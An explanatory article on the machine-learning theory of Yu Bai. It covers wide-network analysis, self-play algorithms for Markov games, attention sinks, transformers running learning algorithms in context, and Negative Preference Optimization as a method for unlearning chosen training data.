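# Yu Bai's theory of in-context learning and work on LLM unlearning

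## Yu Bai's career and other theoretical work

Yu Bai is a machine-learning theorist at OpenAI. Bai is first author of "Transformers as Statisticians" (2023), a mathematical account of how a language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Bai also co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method for making a language model forget chosen training data. Before these papers, Bai worked for several years on the theory of neural networks and games.

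Bai received a PhD in statistics from Stanford University in 2019. The Stanford professor John Duchi's page *Students and Postdoctoral Researchers* lists Bai as a former student who is now a researcher at OpenAI. Between Stanford and OpenAI, Bai worked at Salesforce Research in Palo Alto, the affiliation given on most of Bai's papers. A paper dated November 2024 lists Bai's contribution as work done at Salesforce, which suggests that Bai had moved to OpenAI by then. OpenAI names Bai among the contributors to reasoning research on o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but doesn't specify what Bai did. Yu Bai is a common name, and dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, lists this Bai as *Yu Bai 0017* and has entries for 19 namesakes. Bai's public record is technical, and the papers in that entry include no statement of views on AI risk or alignment.

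### Transformers, in-context learning and unlearning

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a small feed-forward network, each of which adds its output to the vectors.

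An attention head lets one position in the text gather information from other positions. For position $i$ it computes a relevance score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

This conversion, called softmax, makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to one, so a head always has to distribute the same total amount of attention across the positions. The head then averages the positions' "value" vectors using those weights and adds the result to the vector at position $i$.

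A transformer computes new attention weights for every text, using the model's own weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. There are often billions of these model weights, and training sets them through many small adjustments to improve the model's predictions. They contain what the model learned in training, but no single weight holds a fact such as the capital of France, and whatever they encode can surface in any later conversation. By contrast, anyone can read the information in a prompt, which affects only the text at hand and is gone once someone deletes it.

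In-context learning (ICL) is a model's ability to learn from a prompt without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt gives five invented words with their invented plurals, then a sixth word, the model will often produce the right plural.

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Suppose a company has trained a model on a million documents and must now remove the influence of a thousand of them. Those thousand form the forget set, and the other 999,000 form the retain set. The sure way to remove their influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, which yields the retrained model. Doing this for every request would be far too expensive with a large language model, so unlearning methods train the existing model a little more, aiming to bring it close to the retrained model. Because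 unlearning changes only the weights, even a completely successful method can't prevent a user from pasting a forgotten document into the prompt, where the model can read it.

### Wide networks beyond the linear approximation

Bai's early work at Salesforce dealt with much simpler networks. In 2018 and 2019, theorists showed that a very wide neural network, trained by small steps that reduce its error, behaves almost like a linear model, one whose output changes in proportion to changes in its weights. Linear models are easy to analyse, so this result made many proofs possible, but it didn't explain why real networks did better in experiments than their linear approximations. In *Beyond Linearization* (2019), Bai and Jason Lee looked for a setting where the network was no longer linear but could still be analysed mathematically.

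They studied a network with one layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ is a fixed curve, each $a_r$ is fixed at plus or minus one, and training changes only the $w_r$. Write the starting value of each as $w_{0,r}$ and the distance training moves it as $u_r$. Expanding the output in powers of the movement gives a linear term, a quadratic term and smaller ones:

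$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r\,\sigma'(w_{0,r}^\top x)\,(u_r^\top x) \;+\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt m}\sum_r a_r\,\sigma''(w_{0,r}^\top x)\,(u_r^\top x)^2 \;+\; \dots$$

The linear term dominates in ordinary training of a wide network, where each of the $m$ neurons moves by about $1/\sqrt m$. The linear term adds up $m$ contributions of that size and divides by $\sqrt m$, which gives about 1. The quadratic term adds up $m$ contributions of size $1/m$ and divides by $\sqrt m$, which gives $1/\sqrt m$, or a hundredth with 10,000 neurons. Because so many neurons contribute to the change in output, each one barely moves, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short distance.

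Larger movements alone do not help, since they enlarge the linear term too. Bai and Lee, building on an idea of Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, multiplied each neuron's movement by a random sign, plus or minus one. The signs make the neurons' contributions to the linear term largely cancel but leave the quadratic term unchanged, because the square of either sign is one. They then let each neuron move by about $m^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the movement is 0.1, the quadratic term is about 1, and the linear term is about 0.1, when it could have reached 10 without the signs.

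Training a quadratic model, unlike a linear one, might get stuck in a poor solution. Bai and Lee therefore trained on the average error over many draws of the signs, plus a penalty on large movements. They proved that if the network is wide enough, any point where neither slope nor curvature gives a direction that lowers this objective has an error close to that of the best quadratic model. Standard training methods reach such points when a little noise is added.

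The randomized network's advantage is lower sample complexity, meaning that it needs fewer examples to learn. In one task, each input has $d$ entries, each plus or minus one, and the right answer is the product of the first two. Earlier work had proved that the linear model needs on the order of $d^2$ examples on a noisy version of this task. The randomized network needs on the order of $d$, so for a thousand entries it needs roughly a thousand examples instead of a million.

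The comparison is weaker for general polynomials, because Bai and Lee compare their own upper bound with the best known upper bound for the linear model, and the linear model might do better than its bound. The improvement also requires inputs that point in all directions about equally often. Without that condition, the two bounds match. Bai and Lee also introduced the random signs deliberately, so their proofs show that a network can leave the linear regime and benefit from it, but not that ordinary training does so in this way.

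### Self-play and games with many players

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing both sides, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Bai and Jin's *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave the first proofs that a program can learn this way from a limited number of games without restrictive assumptions about the game.

Bai and Jin studied two-player Markov games with up to $S$ states and $H$ steps. At each step, the players act simultaneously, one choosing from $A$ actions and the other from $B$, and their choices determine a reward and the probability of each next state. One player tries to raise the total reward and the other to lower it. Self-play has to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. Learning to beat the current opponent is not enough, because the opponent can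 change strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always plays paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, but loses once the opponent switches to scissors. Bai and Jin therefore scored each round of learning by how much a perfectly informed adversary could exploit the strategies then in use.

Their algorithm keeps two estimates of how good each pair of actions is, one deliberately too high and one too low. The maximizing player uses the high estimate and the minimizing player uses the low one, so both keep trying moves whose value is still uncertain. Each player's best move depends on how the other will choose, so at every state the algorithm solves a small game in which the two players have different payoff tables. These small games are hard to solve in general, and the number of full games the algorithm must play to learn grows with $A \times B$. Bai and Jin proved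 only that any method needs a number growing with $A + B$, and they left the gap as an open question.

Within months, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) closed it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*. The table shows how many games are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Games needed |
|---|---|
| VI-ULCB (Bai and Jin) | $H^4 S^2 AB/\epsilon^2$ |
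| Nash Q-learning (Bai and colleagues) | $H^5 SAB/\epsilon^2$ |
| Nash V-learning (Bai and colleagues) | $H^6 S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Least that any method needs | $H^3 S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ |

The product becomes a sum because V-learning tracks each player's actions separately. Q-learning stores a value for every state and every pair of actions, and it has to try each pair many times to learn those values. V-learning stores one value per state, and each player keeps a running record of only their own actions, treating the opponent's choices as part of the environment. With 100 actions per player, Q-learning's table has 10,000 entries per state, while the two players' records have 200 between them. V-learning's sample requirement has an extra factor of $H$, the number of steps in the game, so it needs fewer samples when both players have more than $H$ actions.

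A less expected result in the same paper is that finding the best reply to one fixed, unknown opponent can be computationally harder than finding an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues showed that when the opponent may follow any rule that depends on the history of play, working out a good reply is as hard as "learning parity with noise", a notoriously difficult problem in computer science. In self-play, the learner controls both sides, so it never faces such an opponent.

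The product of the players' action counts grows exponentially with the number of players, so thirty players with two actions each have over a billion joint choices. Earlier work had proved that finding a Nash equilibrium can require a number of samples exponential in the number of players, even in games of a single step. In *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, Song, Mei and Bai (2021) instead looked for a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium the players may coordinate through a shared random signal, much as drivers do with a traffic light, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. A multi-player form of V-learning finds one in about $H^5 S \max_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ games, where $\max_i A_i$ is the action count of the player with the most options. Adding a thirty-first player with two actions therefore barely changes the number of games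 needed. For a stricter version, in which players also cannot gain by deviating after they see their own part of the signal, the number of games grows with the square of that action count. Two other groups reached similar results at the same time.

The exponential data requirement therefore comes from seeking a Nash equilibrium, not from the size of the game. The easier goal avoids it, but the learner must then accept strategies that depend on a common signal. Song and colleagues found that even Nash equilibria can be learned efficiently in one class of games, potential games, where a single quantity tracks every player's incentive to change strategy. The data needed in these games grows with the sum of the players' action counts. All these results assume that the learner can list every state in a table, which is impossible for Go, let alone for a conversation.

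### Active and dormant attention heads

In his later papers at Salesforce, Bai turned to transformers. Engineers had noticed that in many language models, a large share of attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, even when it is only a start marker with no content. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024), which Bai wrote with Guo, Pai, Jiantao Jiao, Michael Jordan and Song Mei, tries to explain this pattern. Sinks make it harder to handle long texts, compress models to lower numerical precision and interpret attention patterns.

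The team built a toy task small enough to analyse. After most characters in a text, the next one is drawn according to how often it follows that character in Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, each of which is followed by a copy of the character before it. A transformer with a single attention head and a single feed-forward network learned the task almost perfectly, and it developed an attention sink. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character, the one to copy. Everywhere else, it attended to the start marker, whose value vector had shrunk to nearly zero, so the head added almost nothing.

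Guo and colleagues tested this division of labour by disabling the attention head and the feed-forward network in turn. Without the head, the model failed at copying but still predicted from pair frequencies as well as before. Disabling the feed-forward network reduced prediction from pair frequencies to near chance, while copying stayed well above chance. They call the head active at trigger tokens and dormant elsewhere. Because softmax makes attention weights sum to one, a dormant head must still place its attention somewhere, and placing it on a token whose value vector is close to zero has little effect on the output.

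Training drives both effects further than the task requires. When the start marker's value vector is small, attending to it does less harm than attending to any other token, so training raises its attention score. The more attention it receives, the more strongly training pushes its value vector to shrink. Guo and colleagues proved each half of this loop in a simplified model, holding the other half fixed. The score grows like $\frac{1}{2}\log t$ after $t$ units of training time, so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The model also has stable states without a strong sink, so the proof leaves open which states training reaches. In experiments, training reached those with a strong sink.

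The pattern appears in real models. In Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, head 25 of layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers set its output to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. Anyone who edits a model and then tests it only on ordinary prose could break such a head without noticing. This matters for unlearning, which aims to remove one thing and leave the rest intact. In saved copies of OLMo-7B, another open model, attention on the sink rose over the course of training while the sink's value vectors shrank, as the researchers had predicted from the toy task. Guo and colleagues found the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

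Based on this diagnosis, they proposed replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and does not force the attention weights to add up to one. A head with nothing to contribute can then give every token zero weight. On the toy task, this removed the sink without reducing accuracy. Replacing Adam, the usual training algorithm, with plain stochastic gradient descent removed a related symptom, the unusually large vectors that build up at the sink token, but not the sink itself. They tried neither change on a large language model and left open whether removing sinks would improve one.

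Later work has strengthened the case against softmax. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a similar task, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model that does this with very small error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every other position, regardless of how it is trained. If it attended to ordinary tokens at those positions, it would have to erase their content to output zero, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. For models with more layers, the paper proves only that a sink must appear in at least one layer at some position. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task exactly without a sink.

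There is also a provisional answer for large models, from a different method. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues kept softmax and added a gate, a learned multiplier that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing. This eliminated sinks in models with one billion and 15 billion parameters. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. On a long-text test at 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one scored 31.7.

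## How a transformer can run and choose learning algorithms from its prompt

An attention head that is active on code and dormant on prose gives a transformer two ways of working. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already proved that a transformer can do much more. With suitable fixed weights, it can run standard statistical learning procedures on the examples in its prompt and choose the procedure that suits them. They call these procedures base algorithms and the choice in-context algorithm selection.

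The prompts in this theory contain numbers instead of words. Each prompt lists $N$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_j$ (a list of $d$ numbers) and its label $y_j$, and ends with a new input whose label the model must predict. The hidden rule linking inputs to labels changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorize it during training and has to work it out from the examples.

### One step of gradient descent per layer

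Gradient descent fits a rule by repeated small corrections. For a linear rule, which predicts $w \cdot x$, and for squared error, one step with step size $\eta$ is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (w\cdot x_j - y_j)\,x_j$$

Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input. Suppose the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right rule is to double the input. If $w$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.2, the first errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying them by the inputs gives −2 and −8, which average −5, so $w$ moves from 0 to 1. At $w = 1$ the average is −2.5, and $w$ moves to 1.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. After ten steps $w$ is about 1.998, and the prediction for a new input of 3 is 5.994.

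One attention layer can perform one such step. Each token holds an example's input and label, a flag marking it as a training example, and space for the current $w$. A head computes its relevance score from two tokens, and Bai and colleagues chose the weights so that this score equals the error of one token's $w$ on the other token's example, $w \cdot x_j - y_j$. They set the value vector to $-\eta x_j$, so averaging the values, weighted by the scores, gives exactly the correction in the formula, and the layer adds it to $w$. Their attention uses ReLU instead of softmax, so its weights can't be negative, and it therefore needs one head for positive errors and another for negative ones. A stack of $L$ identical layers performs $L$ steps, and a final layer multiplies $w$ by the new input to produce the prediction.

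For most other measures of error, the heads can only approximate the correction, so every layer makes a small mistake. If the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl) and the step size is small enough, a gradient step never moves two values of $w$ further apart. Early mistakes therefore don't grow, and the total after $L$ layers is at most $L$ times the mistake of one layer. If each layer adds a mistake of 0.001, twenty layers are off by at most 0.02. When the loss is not convex, mistakes can grow exponentially. If each step could double the earlier mistakes, the total after twenty layers could exceed 1,000.

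### Ridge regression and the other base algorithms

With noisy labels, a rule that fits the examples too closely will fit the noise as well. Ridge regression guards against this with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large coefficients:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_j - y_j)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer with at most three heads per layer can come within $\epsilon$ of the ridge prediction, using

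$$L = \left\lceil 2\kappa \log\frac{B}{2\epsilon}\right\rceil + 1$$

layers. Here $B$ is a bound on the size of the inputs times the size of the coefficients, and $\kappa$ is the ratio between the loss's steepest and shallowest curvature. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, because each step removes a fixed share of the remaining error. One more decimal digit costs about $4.6\kappa$ layers. That is cheap when $\kappa$ is close to one, but $\kappa$ can be large. With 20 random examples of 20 numbers each and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, it is in the hundreds, and the formula then asks for something like a thousand layers per digit.

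The same approach covers least squares (ridge regression without the penalty), logistic regression (for yes-or-no labels) and other generalized linear models. Logistic regression needs far more heads, on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, because sums of ReLUs only approximate its correction. Lasso, whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, needs only two heads, but its layer count grows like $1/\epsilon$. It also uses the feed-forward networks to set small coefficients to zero after each step. A transformer can also train a small two-layer neural network on the examples in its prompt, using two transformer layers per step, but the guarantee is much weaker because that loss isn't convex.

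### Two ways to choose

In the first selection mechanism, post-ICL validation, the model sets some of the examples aside, fits several candidate rules to the rest, and measures their error on the held-out examples, as a statistician would with an unfamiliar dataset. Its answer is an average over the candidates whose error is close to the lowest.

Suppose the noise in the labels has a typical size $\sigma$ of 0.1 in some prompts and 0.5 in others, and the prompt doesn't state which. In the model of the data that Bai and colleagues use, the ideal penalty is $\lambda = d\sigma^2/N$. With $d = N = 20$, this gives 0.01 for the less noisy prompts and 0.25 for the noisier ones. Using 0.01 on a noisier prompt lets the regression fit noise, while using 0.25 on a less noisy one shrinks coefficients that the data support. A transformer can run both regressions in separate heads, fitting them to perhaps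 15 of the examples, then compare them on the other five. (The ideal penalties rise a little when there are fewer examples to fit.) The comparison takes three more layers, however many candidates there are. The result is nearly as good as the best candidate, provided that error on the held-out examples is a fair guide to error in general, which it often won't be with only five examples.

How close does this come to the best possible answer? The yardstick is the Bayes risk, the lowest average error that any method could reach on a given distribution of problems. With $K$ possible noise levels, the method that attains it blends $K$ ridge regressions, using weights that depend on the examples in a complicated way. The transformer doesn't need to reproduce that blend. For large $N$ and $d$, validation alone gets its error down to

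$$\text{Bayes risk} + O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log K}{N}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

with on the order of $\log N$ layers and $K$ heads. It also approaches the best possible error at each noise level separately, so it does not buy a good average by neglecting one of them. But the gap closes slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many examples. For two noise levels and 20 examples, the expression in brackets comes to about 0.33 before any constant. A model that always answered zero would score only a little over 0.5 on the quiet prompts, so at this size the guarantee says very little.

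In the second mechanism, pre-ICL testing, the model computes a simple statistic of the examples before choosing an algorithm. The main example is the share of labels that equal 0 or 1, which a single attention layer with six heads can compute exactly. If every label is 0 or 1, the transformer outputs the logistic regression prediction. If the labels vary continuously and don't cluster around those two values, it outputs the least squares prediction with high probability. Another test measures how strongly inputs and labels are correlated, which lets the model make a prediction only when there is enough signal.

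### What the proofs leave to training

So far these are statements about weights that someone could write down by hand. Bai and colleagues connect them to training with a bound on how many prompts a transformer must see. For linear regression, a transformer trained on $n$ prompts has an error above that of the best linear rule for each prompt of at most roughly

$$\frac{\kappa d}{\sqrt n} + \frac{d\sigma^2}{N}$$

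ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the price of a finite training set and halves with four times as many prompts. The second is the price of having only $N$ examples in each prompt, and any method has to pay about that much. Similar bounds hold for sparse regression, logistic regression and the mixture of noise levels. Nobody has to build the algorithm into the transformer, which only needs enough layers, enough heads and large enough weights.

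The theorem can't establish that a trained model runs gradient descent or holds out examples for validation, which is the main objection to the theory. The bound assumes that pretraining finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss among all transformers of the given size. Real training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, and no proof in the paper shows that it reaches the lowest-loss weights. Even if it did, the bound limits only the model's error, and a transformer could reach the same error by some other method.

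ReLU attention is a smaller worry. Bai and colleagues describe it as a technical convenience, and it does make the construction easier, since ReLU weights can equal the errors and softmax weights generally can't. Ran-Milo's later result on attention sinks is a reason for some caution, because it describes a task that the two kinds of attention have to solve differently.

### What trained models do

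Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers and compared them with the textbook algorithms. Most training runs lasted 300,000 steps with at least 64 new prompts per step, for a total of at least 19 million prompts. They trained some models on only one kind of problem and others on a mixture.

Models trained at only one noise level, 0.1 or 0.5, were close to optimal at that level and worse at the other. A model trained on both nearly matched the ideal ridge regression at each level. After 20 examples, no ridge regression with a single fixed $\lambda$ did as well across the two. Another model, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, matched least squares on the former and logistic regression on the latter. These models had the architecture of GPT-2, with ordinary softmax attention, and the ReLU version gave similar results, so the ability to adapt is not an artefact of the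 simplified attention.

It is less certain how the trained models do this. As computed above, the construction in the proof can need on the order of a thousand layers per digit of accuracy for 20 examples and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, and these models had 12. Matching the average error of ridge regression is easier than matching each of its predictions, but the gap in layers is so large that the trained models probably use a method that needs fewer layers than plain gradient descent.

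Sparse regression was the only base task on which the transformer fell short. Only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, and the prompt gave ten examples. The transformer beat least squares and matched Lasso at some penalty strengths, but not at the best one. With the usual training objective alone, it had failed to beat least squares, so the researchers added a second objective that pushed its internal vectors towards the true coefficients, and trained for two million steps. The researchers proved that a transformer can run Lasso, but the proof was a poor guide to what training would produce, either because 12 layers were too few or because ordinary training didn't find the solution.

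*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, including Bai, 2023) gives better evidence about mechanism. In its prompts, a fixed neural network transforms each input into a representation, and a linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt then produces the label. The best strategy is to store the fixed network in the transformer's weights and learn the linear rule from the examples. Trained 12-layer models matched the Bayes risk, and the team examined them with probes, which are simple linear fits that test whether a given quantity can be read off a layer's vectors. Probe errors for the representation fell through the lower layers and then rose again, while errors for the final ridge prediction fell steadily towards the top. In one model, the representation appeared at layer 5, the model copied it to the label tokens at layer 6, and learning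 from the examples began at layer 7.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Guo and colleagues also ran a "pasting" experiment. They cut a trained model at layer 4, discarded the lower part, and fed plain linear problems to the upper part through a small trainable adapter. With a one-layer transformer as the adapter, the upper part solved these problems almost optimally. A one-layer transformer alone did about as badly as a trivial guess, so most of the learning must have taken place in the upper layers. In a harder test, where each prompt used one of several representations, the models did not get as close to the Bayes risk, and the probes found signs of post-ICL validation in only some settings. This is direct but patchy support for the selection theory, all of it from synthetic data.

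### From predictions to decisions

In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) extended the theory to models that choose actions. The prompt is a record of past situations, actions and rewards, and the model picks the next action. For training, one algorithm generates the records and an expert labels each situation with the action it recommends. Lin and colleagues proved that the model learns to imitate the expert's average choice given only the record so far. If the expert is the algorithm that generated the records, the model copies that algorithm, and if that algorithm is poor, so is the model, however much data there is. If the expert knows the best action in every situation, the model can't copy it, because the record doesn't contain that knowledge. The model instead learns Thompson sampling, a well-known strategy that picks each action with the probability that it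 is the best one given the evidence.

Training needs more data when the algorithm that generated the records acts differently from the strategy to be imitated. The shortfall in total reward over $T$ rounds has a term that grows like $T^2\sqrt{R/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $R$ measures this difference. $R$ equals one when the two are the same, and an $R$ of 100 requires 100 times as many records for the same guarantee. In the worst case, $R$ grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

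Lin and colleagues also showed that transformers of moderate size can approximate three standard strategies. Two of them, Thompson sampling and LinUCB, are for problems where the reward is a linear function of the action's features. LinUCB adds a bonus to actions whose value is still uncertain. The third, UCB-VI, adds a similar bonus in problems with several steps, much as Bai's self-play algorithms did for games. The construction for LinUCB uses an accelerated form of gradient descent, which needs fewer layers than the plain form. In small experiments over 200 rounds, an eight-layer model trained on records of LinUCB's choices performed about as well as LinUCB. A model trained on optimal actions behaved like Thompson sampling, as predicted, and so did worse than a simpler algorithm that beat Thompson sampling on that task. The trained models did not perform well with shifted rewards or longer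 runs. The constructed transformers would still approximate the same strategies on those inputs, so a match on the training distribution is weak evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

### Do real language models learn this way?

All the models above trained on the very kind of problem that they later faced. A language model trains on ordinary text, and its ability to learn from a prompt emerges as a by-product. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that gradient descent describes this case as well. Their argument starts from an identity. If training adds corrections $e_j x_j^\top$ to a layer with weights $W$, then its output on a new input $q$ is

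$$\Big(W + \sum_j e_j x_j^\top\Big)q = Wq + \sum_j e_j\,(x_j\cdot q)$$

The last sum has the form of attention, with scores $x_j \cdot q$ and values $e_j$. Learning from a prompt would then be a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues found that, on real language tasks, GPT models given examples in a prompt behaved much like models fine-tuned on the same examples. But the identity is exact only for attention without softmax, and different methods can behave alike when both fit the same examples.

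Later work on commercial models has the same limitation. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 numerical examples and compared the models with standard methods such as random forests. The models did regression well with no change to their weights. This shows that they can do the task Bai's theory describes, but not how they do it, and the paper calls the role of gradient descent in pretrained transformers a matter of debate. For language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, it isn't even clear how much a model learns from the examples, since they may mainly indicate which familiar task to perform.

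Shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. The gradient descent construction averages over all the examples, so their order can't affect its answer. Plain gradient descent over the whole prompt therefore cannot be the full explanation of in-context learning.

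## Negative Preference Optimization as an unlearning method

What a model learns in training stays in its weights, unlike the contents of a prompt. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) list information that people may want removed from a model: social security numbers and other private data, passages from copyrighted books such as the Harry Potter novels, and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted, so developers need a way to remove it that takes less computation than retraining.

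### Why gradient ascent collapses

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error. Gradient ascent (GA), on which most earlier unlearning methods for language models relied, runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, GA minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \text{mean over the forget set of } \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

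The hope is that this undoes the original training on those examples and leaves something close to the retrained model.

However, the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand lowers the loss by 4.6, and reducing it further to one in a million lowers the loss by another 4.6, even though the model had stopped giving that answer long before. In a simple classifier, the updates also grow as the probability falls. The update to the right answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that answer's current probability. This factor is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and almost 1 when $p$ is 0.0001, so GA makes the largest updates on examples that the model has already forgotten. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

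Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their runs, the model's general abilities quickly dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, because it is measured against the retrained model, which still writes fluent sentences. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the error on retained data exploding within tens of steps, and excludes GA as a degenerate case from its comparison of 14 methods. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

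### From preference pairs to NPO

Their remedy comes from a method for training models on human preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one as better. Write $r$ for the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, with $r_w$ for the preferred answer and $r_l$ for the other. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is

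$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{mean}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_w - \beta \log r_l\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Minimizing the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. The update gives each pair of answers a large weight when the model ranks them wrongly and a smaller one as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make a language model degenerate.

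A forget set contains answers to avoid but no preferred answers to put in their place. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the $r_w$ term and doubled what was left:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{mean}\,\log \sigma(-\beta \log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{mean}\,\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)$$

The two forms are equal because $\sigma(-t)$ is $1/(1+e^{t})$ and $e^{\beta \log r}$ is $r^\beta$. Unlearning begins at $r = 1$, where the current and reference models are the same. As $r$ falls towards zero, the loss falls towards its lower bound of zero.

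Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \text{mean}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

GA's gradient is the same expression with the fraction replaced by 1. So NPO pushes each example in the same direction as GA, but with a weight that depends on how far the probability of that example's answer has already fallen. The table compares the two for $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO.

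| $r$ | GA loss, change from start | GA weight | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 |
| $10^{-3}$ | −6.9 | 1 | 8.1 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-10}$ | −23.0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-20}$ | −46.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Ratios this extreme can result from much smaller drops in each token's probability, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of 40 tokens, $r$ reaches $10^{-10}$ when each token's probability falls to 56% of its former value. The weight is still close to 1 at the start, so NPO begins much like GA. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later tried to fix this weakness.

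$\beta$ determines how quickly the weight shrinks as $r$ falls. At $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.002 when $r$ is $10^{-3}$. GA is the limiting case of NPO as $\beta$ goes to 0. In that limit, $r^\beta$ and the weight both go to 1 for every $r$, so the weight gives no protection and the gradient becomes that of GA. The loss grows without limit, but only through the term $\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$, which doesn't depend on the model. The rest of the loss approaches the mean of $\log r$, which is the GA loss minus a constant.

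### How fast the two methods move away

Like gradient ascent, NPO has no natural stopping point. Its loss reaches zero only when the model gives the forgotten answers no probability, but a model retrained without the forgotten data would still give them some. The loss doesn't refer to this retrained model, which nobody has in practice. Both methods can at best pass near it before moving away, so NPO leaves more time to stop because it moves more slowly.

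Zhang and colleagues proved how much slower NPO is in a simple case, logistic regression. They measured how far the model's scores (weighted sums of the inputs) on the $n$ forget examples had moved after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Up to constants, the distances are

$$\text{GA: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\eta t}{n} + 1\right)$$

The logarithm comes from the NPO weight. Once an answer is unlikely, moving its score by a distance $b$ shrinks its probability roughly like $e^{-b}$ and the NPO weight like $e^{-\beta b}$. Because $b$ grows at a rate proportional to this weight, it grows like $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta t + 1)$ over $t$ steps. With $\beta = 1$ and all constants set to one, a thousand steps move a single example's score by 1,000 under GA and by about 7 under NPO, and a million steps move it by about 14 under NPO.

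The theorem requires that there be no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the inputs be nearly orthogonal, meaning they barely overlap. Forgetting one example then hardly affects the others. But in a language model all examples share the same weights, and the damage from unlearning comes from that sharing. The theorem also measures movement only on the forget set, so it doesn't limit the effect on other knowledge. For GA, *Stable Forgetting* (2025) has since proved that weights and gradients can diverge in networks with many layers.

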